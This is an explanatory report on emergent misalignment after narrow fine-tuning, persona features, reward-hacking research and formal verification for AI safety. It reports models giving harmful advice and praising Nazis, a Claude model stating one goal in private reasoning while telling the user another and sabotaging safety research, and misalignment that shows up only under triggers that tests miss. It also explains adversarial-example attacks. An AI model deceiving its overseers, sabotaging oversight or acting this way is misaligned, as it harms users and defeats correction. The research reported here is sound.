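Forecasts based on scale cover what happens when developers make a model larger or train it for longer. But developers also often fine-tune finished models on small, specialised datasets, which can change a model's behaviour a great deal without changing its size. In early 2025, researchers reported that fine-tuning a language model to write code with hidden security flaws also led it to praise Nazis and give dangerous advice when people asked about things unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means that the model behaves harmfully even when the user has not asked for anything harmful.

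### The insecure-code experiment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which first appeared as a preprint in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a reply that contained code with a security flaw and no warning or explanation. They had filtered out anything that openly referred to security. After fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests.

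The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An unmodified GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 100 on how well it fitted human values, and answers below 30 counted as misaligned. The researchers used a second grade to exclude answers that made little sense. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, the fine-tuned model sometimes listed leading Nazis and sometimes Gandhi and Martin Luther King.

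Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code written for the same requests produced almost no misalignment. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code also produced almost none when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a computer security class. A model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned, whereas the insecure-code model was broadly misaligned but usually still refused openly harmful requests.

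A forecast based on scale would have missed this effect. The secure and insecure datasets have the same number of examples and nearly the same requests, and the researchers fine-tuned the same model on each, so a scaling law gives the same forecast for both. Similarly, the classical complexity measures could not distinguish true labels from random ones.

Tests on smaller models would not have helped much either. With the insecure code, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini showed very little misalignment, while the rate for GPT-4.1, a newer model than GPT-4o, was about 50%. James Chua and colleagues later fine-tuned two models on subtly harmful advice. The replies to referees in the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper give their rates of misaligned answers:

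| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 18% | 48% |
| Legal advice | 5% | 40% |
| Security advice | 14% | 51% |

### A result that researchers did not expect

The team found the effect by accident, according to an interview that Owain Evans, the paper's senior researcher and leader of the research group Truthful AI, gave to Filan (2025). The team had been testing whether models can describe their own behaviour. When they asked models trained on insecure code to rate their own alignment from 0 to 100, the ratings were surprisingly low. Jan Betley wondered whether the models really were misaligned, and tried questions unrelated to code. Evans was sceptical at first, because fine-tuning might have broken the model and made its answers random.

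The team also ran a small survey, which Evans described in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. They asked people to predict the outcome without telling them that the team already had a surprising result, and the respondents did not expect what the team had found. The survey was too small and informal to measure how surprising the result was to the field as a whole. But the researchers know of nobody who had predicted this kind of behaviour, according to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

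Hiding the result was important because findings often look obvious once they are known. One of *Nature*'s referees called the effect unsurprising, since earlier work had found a single direction in models' internal signals that controls whether they refuse requests. Betley and colleagues replied that refusing harmful requests differs from giving harmful answers to innocent ones, and their control experiments support this distinction. Another referee found the jump from insecure code to hostility towards people "very surprising".

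### Low rates and chosen questions

The 20% figure comes from questions the researchers selected for bringing out the behaviour. On 48 questions they fixed in advance, the rate for GPT-4o was 6%, and a referee noted that it was around 3% or less for the other models. Asking for answers as Python strings, which look more like the training data, increased the rate in every insecure-code model.

Betley and colleagues replied that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers at much higher rates on the questions fixed in advance, and that other teams had reached 40% with other datasets. They consider the exact rate less important than the contrast with the original model, which gave no misaligned answers. Evans adds that even a thoroughly malicious model might give a harmless answer to a question about a dinner party, so nobody should expect a rate of 100%.

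Criticism of the grading is harder to answer. The post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, that scored as misaligned after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets. People who read the answers found that the usual method had counted several types of answer as misaligned that should not qualify. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or the cut-off substantially changes the misalignment rate for the same answers. It proposes comparing each fine-tuned model with the original model and with a matching model fine-tuned on harmless data.

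These problems make it risky to compare rates from different studies. They do not account for the original finding, because that study tested the secure-code models with the same questions and judge. It is less certain how widely the effect occurs. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both from families with more than 200 billion parameters. In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues had found it in models with as few as half a billion parameters, fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Part of Evans's explanation for the difference is that small models may recognise bad advice more easily than a security flaw.

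### A change of character

In Evans's explanation, a chatbot's model plays a character, the assistant. Fine-tuning has to make insecure code more likely, and one way is to make the assistant more malicious. A malicious assistant will also give harmful answers on other subjects. The model saw each of the 6,000 varied requests only once, so it had little chance to memorise them.

The model could instead have learned to play an assistant who sabotages code but is otherwise kind. Evans suggests that such a character is too strange to be likely, because the original training text contains few or no examples of it. Suppose that before fine-tuning, generally malicious characters are 50 times as likely as kind saboteurs. Both fit the insecure-code examples equally well, so the odds stay at 50 to 1 however many of these examples there are. If the training data also includes good answers to ordinary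 questions, and the malicious character gives a good answer half the time while the kind saboteur always does, each good answer halves the odds. Ten of them bring the odds down to about 1 to 20.

Nobody has shown that fine-tuning works like this calculation, but the explanation fits the control experiments. Writing insecure code for a class is not malicious, so training on it gives no reason to change the character. A *Nature* referee suggested more simply that mentioning a class is just a strong harmless cue. Betley and colleagues replied with evidence from other datasets and from the models' internals, but it does not fully rule out the referee's explanation.

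The erosion of safety training by narrow fine-tuning, the rival explanation proposed in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), cannot be the whole cause, because the effect also appears in models that never had safety training. Betley and colleagues found it in a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had only been pretrained. Their test was imperfect, because the model answered every question with code and they had to embed the questions in a web application. But OpenAI found the same effect in a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training and could answer normally.

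Turner and colleagues showed how small the change to a model can be. They could produce the effect by adding a single simple update to one of the matrices W that a network multiplies its signals by:

W(new) x = W x + (b · x) a

Here x is the incoming signal, and a and b are learned lists of numbers. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the update has 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million. It moves every signal in the same direction, a, and the input affects only how far. This makes a general shift easy to learn, as the character explanation requires.

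They also reported an abrupt change in the update partway through training, which could have been a warning sign. However, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that such changes do not consistently accompany misaligned behaviour.

### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the malicious character inside GPT-4o. They first widened the range of training data by writing correct and incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned models on one field at a time. All the incorrect datasets caused misalignment. For instance, after training on bad car advice, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

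The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal signals into 2.1 million features. They picked 1,000 that had become much more active after fine-tuning and added each in turn to the original GPT-4o's signals. Ten features were best at making it misaligned. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Subtracting it from a misaligned model's signals suppressed the harmful answers.

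This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour, but it is not a successful forecast, because the researchers selected features that had this effect. The same features also worked across models trained on different kinds of bad advice, which is more impressive. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, then found similar features in four open-weight models and could make aligned models misaligned up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found many stories about villains and domination. The replication matters because sparse autoencoders have done poorly on other tasks.

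Wang and colleagues also found that the toxic persona feature sometimes revealed a problem before misaligned answers appeared in their ordinary tests. This is a prediction, but it requires a model that has already gone through at least some of the fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal signals on the test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, to predict its alignment scores afterwards. This comes closest to the forecast that was missing in 2025, but it predicts how a known effect will vary, and someone would still have had to suspect the effect to choose those questions.

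### Learning to cheat

The insecure-code dataset is artificial, and one of *Nature*'s referees doubted that anyone would train a real product on it. A more realistic danger comes from reinforcement learning. If a programming task has a loophole, the model may learn to get the reward without solving the task.

Anthropic studied this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). According to Evans, the company gave a Claude model its standard coding training, which included some tasks the model could cheat on. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to coding. When asked about its goals, it sometimes wrote in its private reasoning that it wanted as much reward as possible, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful. When the researchers let it work on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

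Anthropic reduced the effect with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to cheat, but cheating with permission does not imply a malicious character, so the model is less likely to adopt one. This is the best example so far of the character explanation predicting something new. The prediction was not very bold, because the experiment with requested insecure code had already suggested it, but it held in a much more realistic setting.

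The explanation is less useful for predicting how far the misbehaviour will spread. Wang and colleagues had also trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, and found more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment. Anthropic uses "helpful-only" models, which answer harmful requests, to measure dangerous abilities. Evans said that some of these models later turned out to be partly misaligned, which Anthropic had not intended or expected.

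### Harmless data with unexpected effects

Evans's team then tested whether a model could become misaligned from data that contain no bad behaviour. They fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. The model then gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, although the training data left out politics. The character explanation had suggested that this might happen, but Evans said that the team had to adjust the set-up to make it work.

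Another result surprised the same team. After they fine-tuned a model to answer with obsolete 19th-century bird names, it began to behave as if it were living in that century, citing the electric telegraph as a recent invention and repeating old beliefs about women. The effect appears in some models but not others, and the team does not yet know why. Even the people who best understood the after-the-fact explanation for such results did not predict this one.

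*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a case that the character explanation does not seem to cover. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. A second model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned. In a related experiment, a liking for owls passed from one model to another, and Evans's team found the effect much stronger when both models came from the same original. He infers that the numbers probably do not carry a meaning that other models could pick up. A developer who inspected the data would therefore find no hint of the problem.

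### Remedies and hidden triggers

Several remedies reduce emergent misalignment in ordinary tests. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed it in the insecure-code model by training the model further on 200 good examples. Mixing good examples into the original data also helps, but the number needed depends on the subject. Misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure, whereas in medical data it appeared when 25% of the examples gave bad advice.

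Another option is to stop training early, though Betley and colleagues doubted that this would work. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the secure and insecure models began to differ in misalignment after about 40 training steps, while performance on the coding task was still improving. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that, in most of its cases, stopping early avoided misalignment and kept over 90% of task performance. The two results are compatible, since stopping early can still be useful if developers accept somewhat lower task performance.

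Experiments by Rao and colleagues give a reason for caution about quick fixes. Models seemed to recover rapidly when trained on good data, but most of this recovery disappeared once the researchers controlled for response length, which had differed between the good and bad datasets.

A more serious problem is that a remedy may only restrict where the misalignment appears. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), which Evans discussed with 80,000 Hours, makes this argument about common remedies such as mixing in good data, further training and inoculation prompting. Models given these remedies answer the standard questions normally, but the misaligned answers return when a prompt resembles the original bad data, for example by including Python code. The calculation with the two characters suggests why: good answers to ordinary questions are evidence against a character that is malicious everywhere,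 but not against one that is malicious only when code is involved.

In one of Evans's examples, a model was fine-tuned on recipes that included a poisonous ingredient if they contained fish or seafood and were otherwise normal. The model suggested freelance work when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry.

Ordinary testing could easily miss misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. If a model gives harmful answers 5% of the time on every subject, a sample of 100 answers has a more than 99% chance of including at least one. But if it gives them only when someone mentions the sea, it can pass any number of tests that don't mention the sea. Evans thinks that testing in a very wide range of contexts might at least raise suspicion. He would prefer to detect misalignment by looking inside the model, but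 does not think that current methods work well enough to replace tests of behaviour.

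## Mathematical proofs about a network's behaviour

Tests can miss misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts. A proof covers every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried. Researchers have proved useful facts about neural networks, but mostly about how they respond to small changes in images. Interest in such proofs grew after researchers discovered in 2013 that very small changes to an image can fool a classifier.

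### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to each that would produce a chosen wrong answer. The search resembles training, except that it adjusts the picture instead of the weights. It succeeded for every picture they tried on every network they studied. In one set of examples, AlexNet labelled all the altered pictures "ostrich". The average change was about 0.65% of the brightness range, which people could hardly see. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

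Random changes to a picture do much less damage than carefully chosen ones. On handwritten digits, carefully chosen changes of about 6% of the brightness range reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits hard to read, yet accuracy was still 51%. Testing random changes to a picture would therefore be unlikely to find the small changes that cause errors.

The altered pictures often fooled other networks too, including some trained from scratch on different data. Among six models trained on handwritten digits, between 2% and 87% of the examples made for one model also fooled another. An attacker can therefore sometimes use their own network to prepare an attack on one they can't access.

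### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that the main cause of adversarial examples is that neural networks are close to linear. A linear classifier adds up weighted input values, so an attacker can raise every value with a positive weight and lower every value with a negative one, and every change increases the total. If each of n values changes by ε and the weights have average magnitude m, the total rises by ε × m × n, so the effect grows with the number of values.

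A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue one. Suppose every weight has a size of 0.01 and every value changes by one brightness step out of 255. The total then moves by about 5.9. If the same changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the total would typically move by only 0.015. (Unexplained errors inside a network can add up in the same way, which is what weakened the compact proofs about small transformers.)

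Neural networks are not linear, but engineers build them from nearly linear pieces because these are easier to train. For small changes to a picture, the loss therefore behaves roughly like a linear function of the pixel values. This suggests an attack that takes a single step:

x(new) = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the picture, and the gradient ∇ₓL lists how fast the loss L rises as each pixel value increases. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range. The altered digits were still readable, but one network got 89.4% of them wrong. The success of such a crude attack is good evidence for their explanation.

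They also trained the network on adversarial examples, which reduced its error on altered digits to 17.9%. But resisting one attack does not prove that a network will resist a better one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that many defences of this kind later failed against stronger attacks. They wanted a defence that would hold against every attack of a given size.

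### Randomised smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a new one that decides by vote. To classify a picture, a computer makes many copies of it and adds different random noise to each. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The original classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label becomes the answer.

Suppose the winning label gets at least a share pA of the votes, and no other label gets more than pB. The new classifier will then give the same answer for every picture within a distance R of the original:

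R = (s/2) × (q(pA) − q(pB))

The function q is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so q(0.5) is 0, q(0.99) is 2.33 and q(0.01) is −2.33. If s = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, then R = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The guarantee works because an attacker who moves the picture a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. If d is small compared with s, the old and new clouds overlap so much that few votes can change. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst possible case, in which the original classifier switches labels at a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. With the numbers above, the winning label keeps at least these shares of the vote:

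| Size of the change (d) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.16 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible share | 99% | 91% | 63% | 50% | 25% |

Beyond 1.16, the label could lose its majority. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because some classifier with the same shares would change its answer just outside R.

The theorem assumes nothing about the original classifier, so it applies even to networks that nobody can explain. However, a computer can only estimate the vote shares from a sample of noisy copies, so there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. Larger radii also take many more copies. If all 1,000 copies in a sample get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that the label's true share is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of 1.23 when s = 0.5. With 100,000 copies that all get the same label, the radius rises only to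 1.91.

These distances are smaller than they may sound. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A distance of 1 is enough to change one value from black to full brightness, or 1,000 values by 8 brightness steps each. But changing all 150,528 values by one step gives a distance of 1.52, which is outside the radius of 1.16. In a picture of that size, the average change that fooled AlexNet would have a distance of about 2.5.

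Cohen and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and for which R is at least the stated radius:

| Radius | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 | 49 |
| 1 | 57 | 37 |
| 2 | 57 | 19 |
| 3 | 44 | 12 |

More noise makes larger radii possible but also makes the pictures harder to recognise, so ordinary accuracy falls. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) later raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 49% to 56% by adding adversarial training. Researchers can also use a second network to remove the noise before classification. The ImageNet experiments in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) combine a denoising network of 552 million parameters with a classifier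 of 87 million, so smoothing can be used with large networks.

### A stable answer can still be wrong

Smoothing certifies that the classifier's answer will stay the same near one picture, but that answer may be wrong. A classifier that labels everything "frog" never changes its answer, so its certified radius is infinite. If 99% of the noisy copies of a picture of a lorry get the label "bird", the theorem guarantees the label "bird" for every picture within the radius.

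Certified accuracy leaves out such mistakes because researchers know the correct labels of the test pictures, but nobody has the correct label for a new picture when the network is in use. The ImageNet figure of 49% averages worst-case claims over one collection of pictures, and it could be much lower for pictures from another source.

The certificate also covers only changes that are small by this measure of distance. Dimming a picture slightly or shifting it one pixel sideways can alter nearly every value, so the total change can easily exceed the radius even though people see the same object. An attacker could also make a visible change, such as putting a sticker on a road sign. The defences that researchers have tested for language models have not given comparable assurance.

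### Verifying the network itself

Network verification aims to prove that a network's own output obeys a rule for every input in a set, whereas smoothing gives a guarantee about a vote among the network's outputs on noisy copies of an input. Exact methods determine whether any input in the set breaks the rule, while conservative methods either prove that none does or reach no conclusion. According to Cohen and colleagues, exact methods in 2019 worked only on networks with up to about 100,000 internal values.

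A tiny network shows how these methods work. It has one input x, between −1 and 1, and two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). It outputs the sum of the two units, and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit is between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges shows only that the output is between 0 and 2. This range is too loose because the units can never both be 1.

We can fix this by splitting the input range at 0. When x is positive, the second unit is 0, and when x is negative, the first unit is 0. So the output is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the claim.

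The best tools calculate tighter ranges than this and split only where they need to, but every split can double the number of cases. A proof that had to split on 50 units could involve about 10^15 cases.

Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A year later, eleven teams entered 13 tools, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. For each problem, a tool has to prove that a property holds or find an input that breaks it. The networks in the 2026 problems varied greatly in size:

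| Problem | Parameters | Values that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a controlled system within safe limits | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
| Detecting aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifying small pictures with transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifying small pictures into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Classifying ImageNet pictures with VGG-16 | 138 million | about 150,000 |

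The table gives the sizes of the networks that the organisers set, so a large network there does not mean that a tool proved much about it. The problems for VGG-16, for instance, range from changing one pixel to changing every pixel.

The claims about the smallest networks are the most useful for safety. In the control problems, the tool must prove that the system stays within its limits whenever it starts in a given region, not just when it starts near a few examples. This is feasible partly because two to six numbers describe the whole state.

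The transformers had to be unusually small to make verification practical. They had two or three layers, and the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is tiny by today's standards, is more than 1,600 times as large as they were. They got only about 60% of ordinary test pictures right. The task was to prove that changing each pixel value by at most one brightness step would not alter the answer.

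Verification can also take too long for networks that researchers have trained to make their robustness provable. For one of the 2026 problems, Konstantin Kaulen trained six such image classifiers and gave the competition's strongest tool up to 1,000 seconds per picture. It ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 pictures. Results for three of the networks, which classify CIFAR-10 pictures, show how accuracy and provable robustness can conflict:

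| Network | Largest change per value (brightness steps) | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Out of time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| Wider | 2 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| Standard width | 8 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |

The wider network was more accurate on ordinary pictures, but its certified accuracy was about six percentage points lower. The share of pictures on which the tool ran out of time was nearly eight points higher, so the wider network may be just as robust but take longer to verify. Requiring robustness to larger changes reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures far more.

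### Mistakes in the verifiers

A proof is only as reliable as the tool that produces it. In the main part of the 2026 competition, the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems and had one answer marked incorrect. NeuralSAT had 94 answers marked incorrect, and Agate, an early version of a new tool, had 955. These counts include cases where a tool claimed to have found a violation but gave no valid example. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can detect a false proof only if another tool finds an input that contradicts it. In the long term, they want every tool to supply proofs that separate software can check.

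Rounding creates another gap, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic but computers round. An input very close to the boundary between two answers may therefore break the rule on one computer but not on another. For 2026, the organisers judged every claimed violation with the same version of the software. This made the judging repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying problem remains.

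### Rice's theorem

Better tools will handle more networks, but no tool can verify every possible computer program. Henry Rice proved in the 1950s that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that behaviour. Behaviour here means what a program does, regardless of how it is written.

The proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem, which showed that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for whether a program ever sends the command "open valve". To find out whether a program P stops, they could write a new program that runs P with all its commands blocked and then sends "open valve". The new program sends the command only if P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

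Rice's theorem rules out a universal checker, but not proofs about particular programs. For example, we can prove that a program that only prints "hello" and stops never opens a valve. Checkers can also avoid the theorem's limit by sometimes returning "don't know", as conservative verification tools do. Engineers can then choose a design that the checker can approve, just as a bridge builder needs only a design that can be shown to hold.

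The theorem does not apply to a fixed network with a limit on the length of its input. Such a network takes a limited number of steps to produce each output and has a finite number of possible inputs, so someone could in principle try them all, although a language model has far too many for this to be practical. The theorem matters more for an AI agent that can write and run its own programs without a fixed limit on memory or time. Even then, its developers could restrict it to programs that come with a proof.

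### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to apply the same idea to an AI system's effects on the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and his co-authors set out a general framework for giving a system a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee needs a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of what must or must not happen. It also needs a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a probability, such as a less than one in a million chance of a harmful event each year.

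Suppose an AI system schedules the pump for a rainwater tank that overflows at 10 metres. The specification is that the tank never overflows. According to the world model, rain raises the level by at most 0.3 metres a minute, and the pump lowers it by 0.5. A simple rule is to check the level every minute and, if it is above 9.5 metres, run the pump for the next minute.

The proof of the rule has two cases. If the level is 9.5 metres or lower, it can reach at most 9.8 metres a minute later, even with the pump off. If the level is above 9.5 metres, the pump is on and the level falls by at least 0.2 metres. So a tank that starts at or below 9.5 metres never rises above 9.8 metres.

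The AI system can be a network that nobody understands. A short program, the gatekeeper, checks each schedule and rejects any that would break the rule. When the water is lower, the system can still save electricity by choosing when to pump. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires a model of the world with only enough detail for the specification and the setting. The model should cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. For the tank, that means assuming the heaviest rain that could fall instead of the average.

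### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme to develop this approach. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple's direction and should finish at the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help persuade people to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

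ARIA's programme website, *Safeguarded AI*, describes how the plan has changed. The plan originally had three strands. In the first, theorists would develop mathematical languages for world models, specifications and proofs, and ARIA funded 22 projects to do this. In the second, another organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning needed to use these languages. In the third, other teams would apply the results in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA had chosen nine of these teams by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

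In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine learning strand. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the required abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money into tools for modelling and proof.

ARIA later cancelled the second phase of applications in physical industries and shifted its focus to cybersecurity. It had wanted to show that gatekeepers were a much safer way to deploy AI than general-purpose chat, on the assumption that AI systems with dangerous uses might not become openly available. ARIA concluded that this assumption was false. The first-phase projects could continue to their planned end.

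Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, published a revised plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient by helping AI agents write software and hardware designs that come with proofs. ARIA has awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose goals include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android phones. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate "red team" attacks what they build. A further round offers each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million, with a deadline of 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

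The programme has therefore moved from guaranteeing what AI systems do towards checking what they produce. This is easier, because a proof about a program is valid regardless of who or what wrote the program. But checking outputs gives much less assurance about a general-purpose chatbot, whose answers do not come with proofs.

### Proofs written by AI

In a formal proof, every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it. For example, it takes some work to discover that 8,633 is 89 × 97, but a single multiplication confirms it. An AI system can therefore search for proofs without anyone having to trust it, as long as people trust the much smaller program that checks the result.

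Dalrymple argues that such a checker is also harder to cheat than ordinary software tests. A model can learn to cheat on tests by writing programs that handle only the test cases, but a proof has to cover every case in the specification.

Verified software has worked well in practice. Ammann cites a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which attackers tried to break into systems, including a manned helicopter, that had formally verified parts. Those parts, which included the operating system core seL4, withstood the attacks. But the effort needed for such proofs has grown steeply with the size of the software, and ARIA is betting that AI can make large proofs practical.

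AI can also help prove that a neural network controls a machine safely. One method is to find a quantity that decreases at every step, which shows that the machine will settle. If each correction multiplies a robot arm's error by −0.5, the squared error falls to a quarter of its previous value, which proves that the arm approaches its target from any starting position. For a complicated machine, nobody can write down a suitable quantity by hand, but a second neural network may learn one. A verifier then has to confirm that the quantity decreases everywhere in the stated region.

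### Objections and replies

Many harms are hard to specify. Engineers can define an overflowing tank exactly, but nobody has a comparable definition of manipulating a user or giving dangerous medical advice. Even the task itself may be hard to describe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket, but not one that recognises their mother the way they do.

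A narrow specification can also miss an important harm. The scheduler could keep the tank from overflowing by pumping the water into a neighbour's cellar, and the proof would still be correct. Supporters reply that guarantees are useful in narrow fields where people can agree on the important harms. That is a good reason to use them for power grids or firewalls, but it doesn't apply to most of what people ask chatbots to do. Ammann also notes that someone has to decide which risks are acceptable, and she wants the people affected to have a say.

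World models can be wrong too. If a storm raises the water by 0.6 metres a minute, the level can rise from 9.5 to 10.1 metres and overflow the tank, even though the proof contains no mistake. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that reliable world models remain difficult to build. Building one can be slow even for a single industry. To model pharmaceutical supply chains, a team funded by ARIA began by interviewing more than 80 people who work in them.

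One answer is to measure the error and allow for it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites evidence that AI systems can learn world models with measurable errors. If the estimate of the rain might be too low by 0.1 metres a minute, the level can reach 9.9 metres and the tank is still safe. But errors measured in ordinary weather may be much smaller than those in an unprecedented storm. Ammann therefore also wants systems to compare their observations with the world model while they run, and to hand over to a backup controller when something goes wrong. This helps only if the warning comes early enough, because at 0.6 metres a minute even a working pump could not stop the water rising.

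A related objection is that a proof describes a mathematical model of the system, not the physical one. The pump can break, a sensor can give a false reading, or someone can install a different program from the one in the proof. Calculations about bridges have the same kinds of gaps and are still useful. A proof also rules out some weaknesses, so attackers have to find a false assumption or something the specification omits. That is why ARIA asks its cybersecurity teams to state their assumptions clearly and has a red team attack the finished systems.

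Making proofs easier to produce addresses the old complaint that verification takes too much work, but it does not make specifications or world models more accurate. As AI takes over more of the proving, safety depends increasingly on what people ask it to prove. Ammann wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and awkward cases before they rely on a proof. If an AI system also drafts the specification, it could leave out an important harm and then produce a valid proof that covers everything else. How much of this work people can safely give to AI depends on how reliable and well aligned the systems are, which Ammann lists among the programme's open questions.

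## How much safety testing can establish

Nobody can write a precise specification for most of what people ask chatbots to do, so the evidence that a chatbot is safe comes mainly from testing. Testers give the model many prompts and count the harmful answers. Even if they find none, the model may fail occasionally. Simple statistics put an upper limit on how often it fails, provided that the tests resemble real use.

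### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on each use with probability p, independently of other uses. The chance that it passes all of n tests is (1 − p)^n. With 10,000 tests and a failure rate of 0.1%, that chance is about 0.005%, so a clean result would practically rule out such a high rate. With a failure rate of 0.01%, the chance is 37%, so a clean result would be unsurprising.

The usual convention is to rule out any failure rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains satisfies

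(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three: after n clean tests, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Drug regulators use it for side effects that did not occur in any trial participant, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. For a model that people use 100 million times a day, it gives these limits:

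| Clean tests | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

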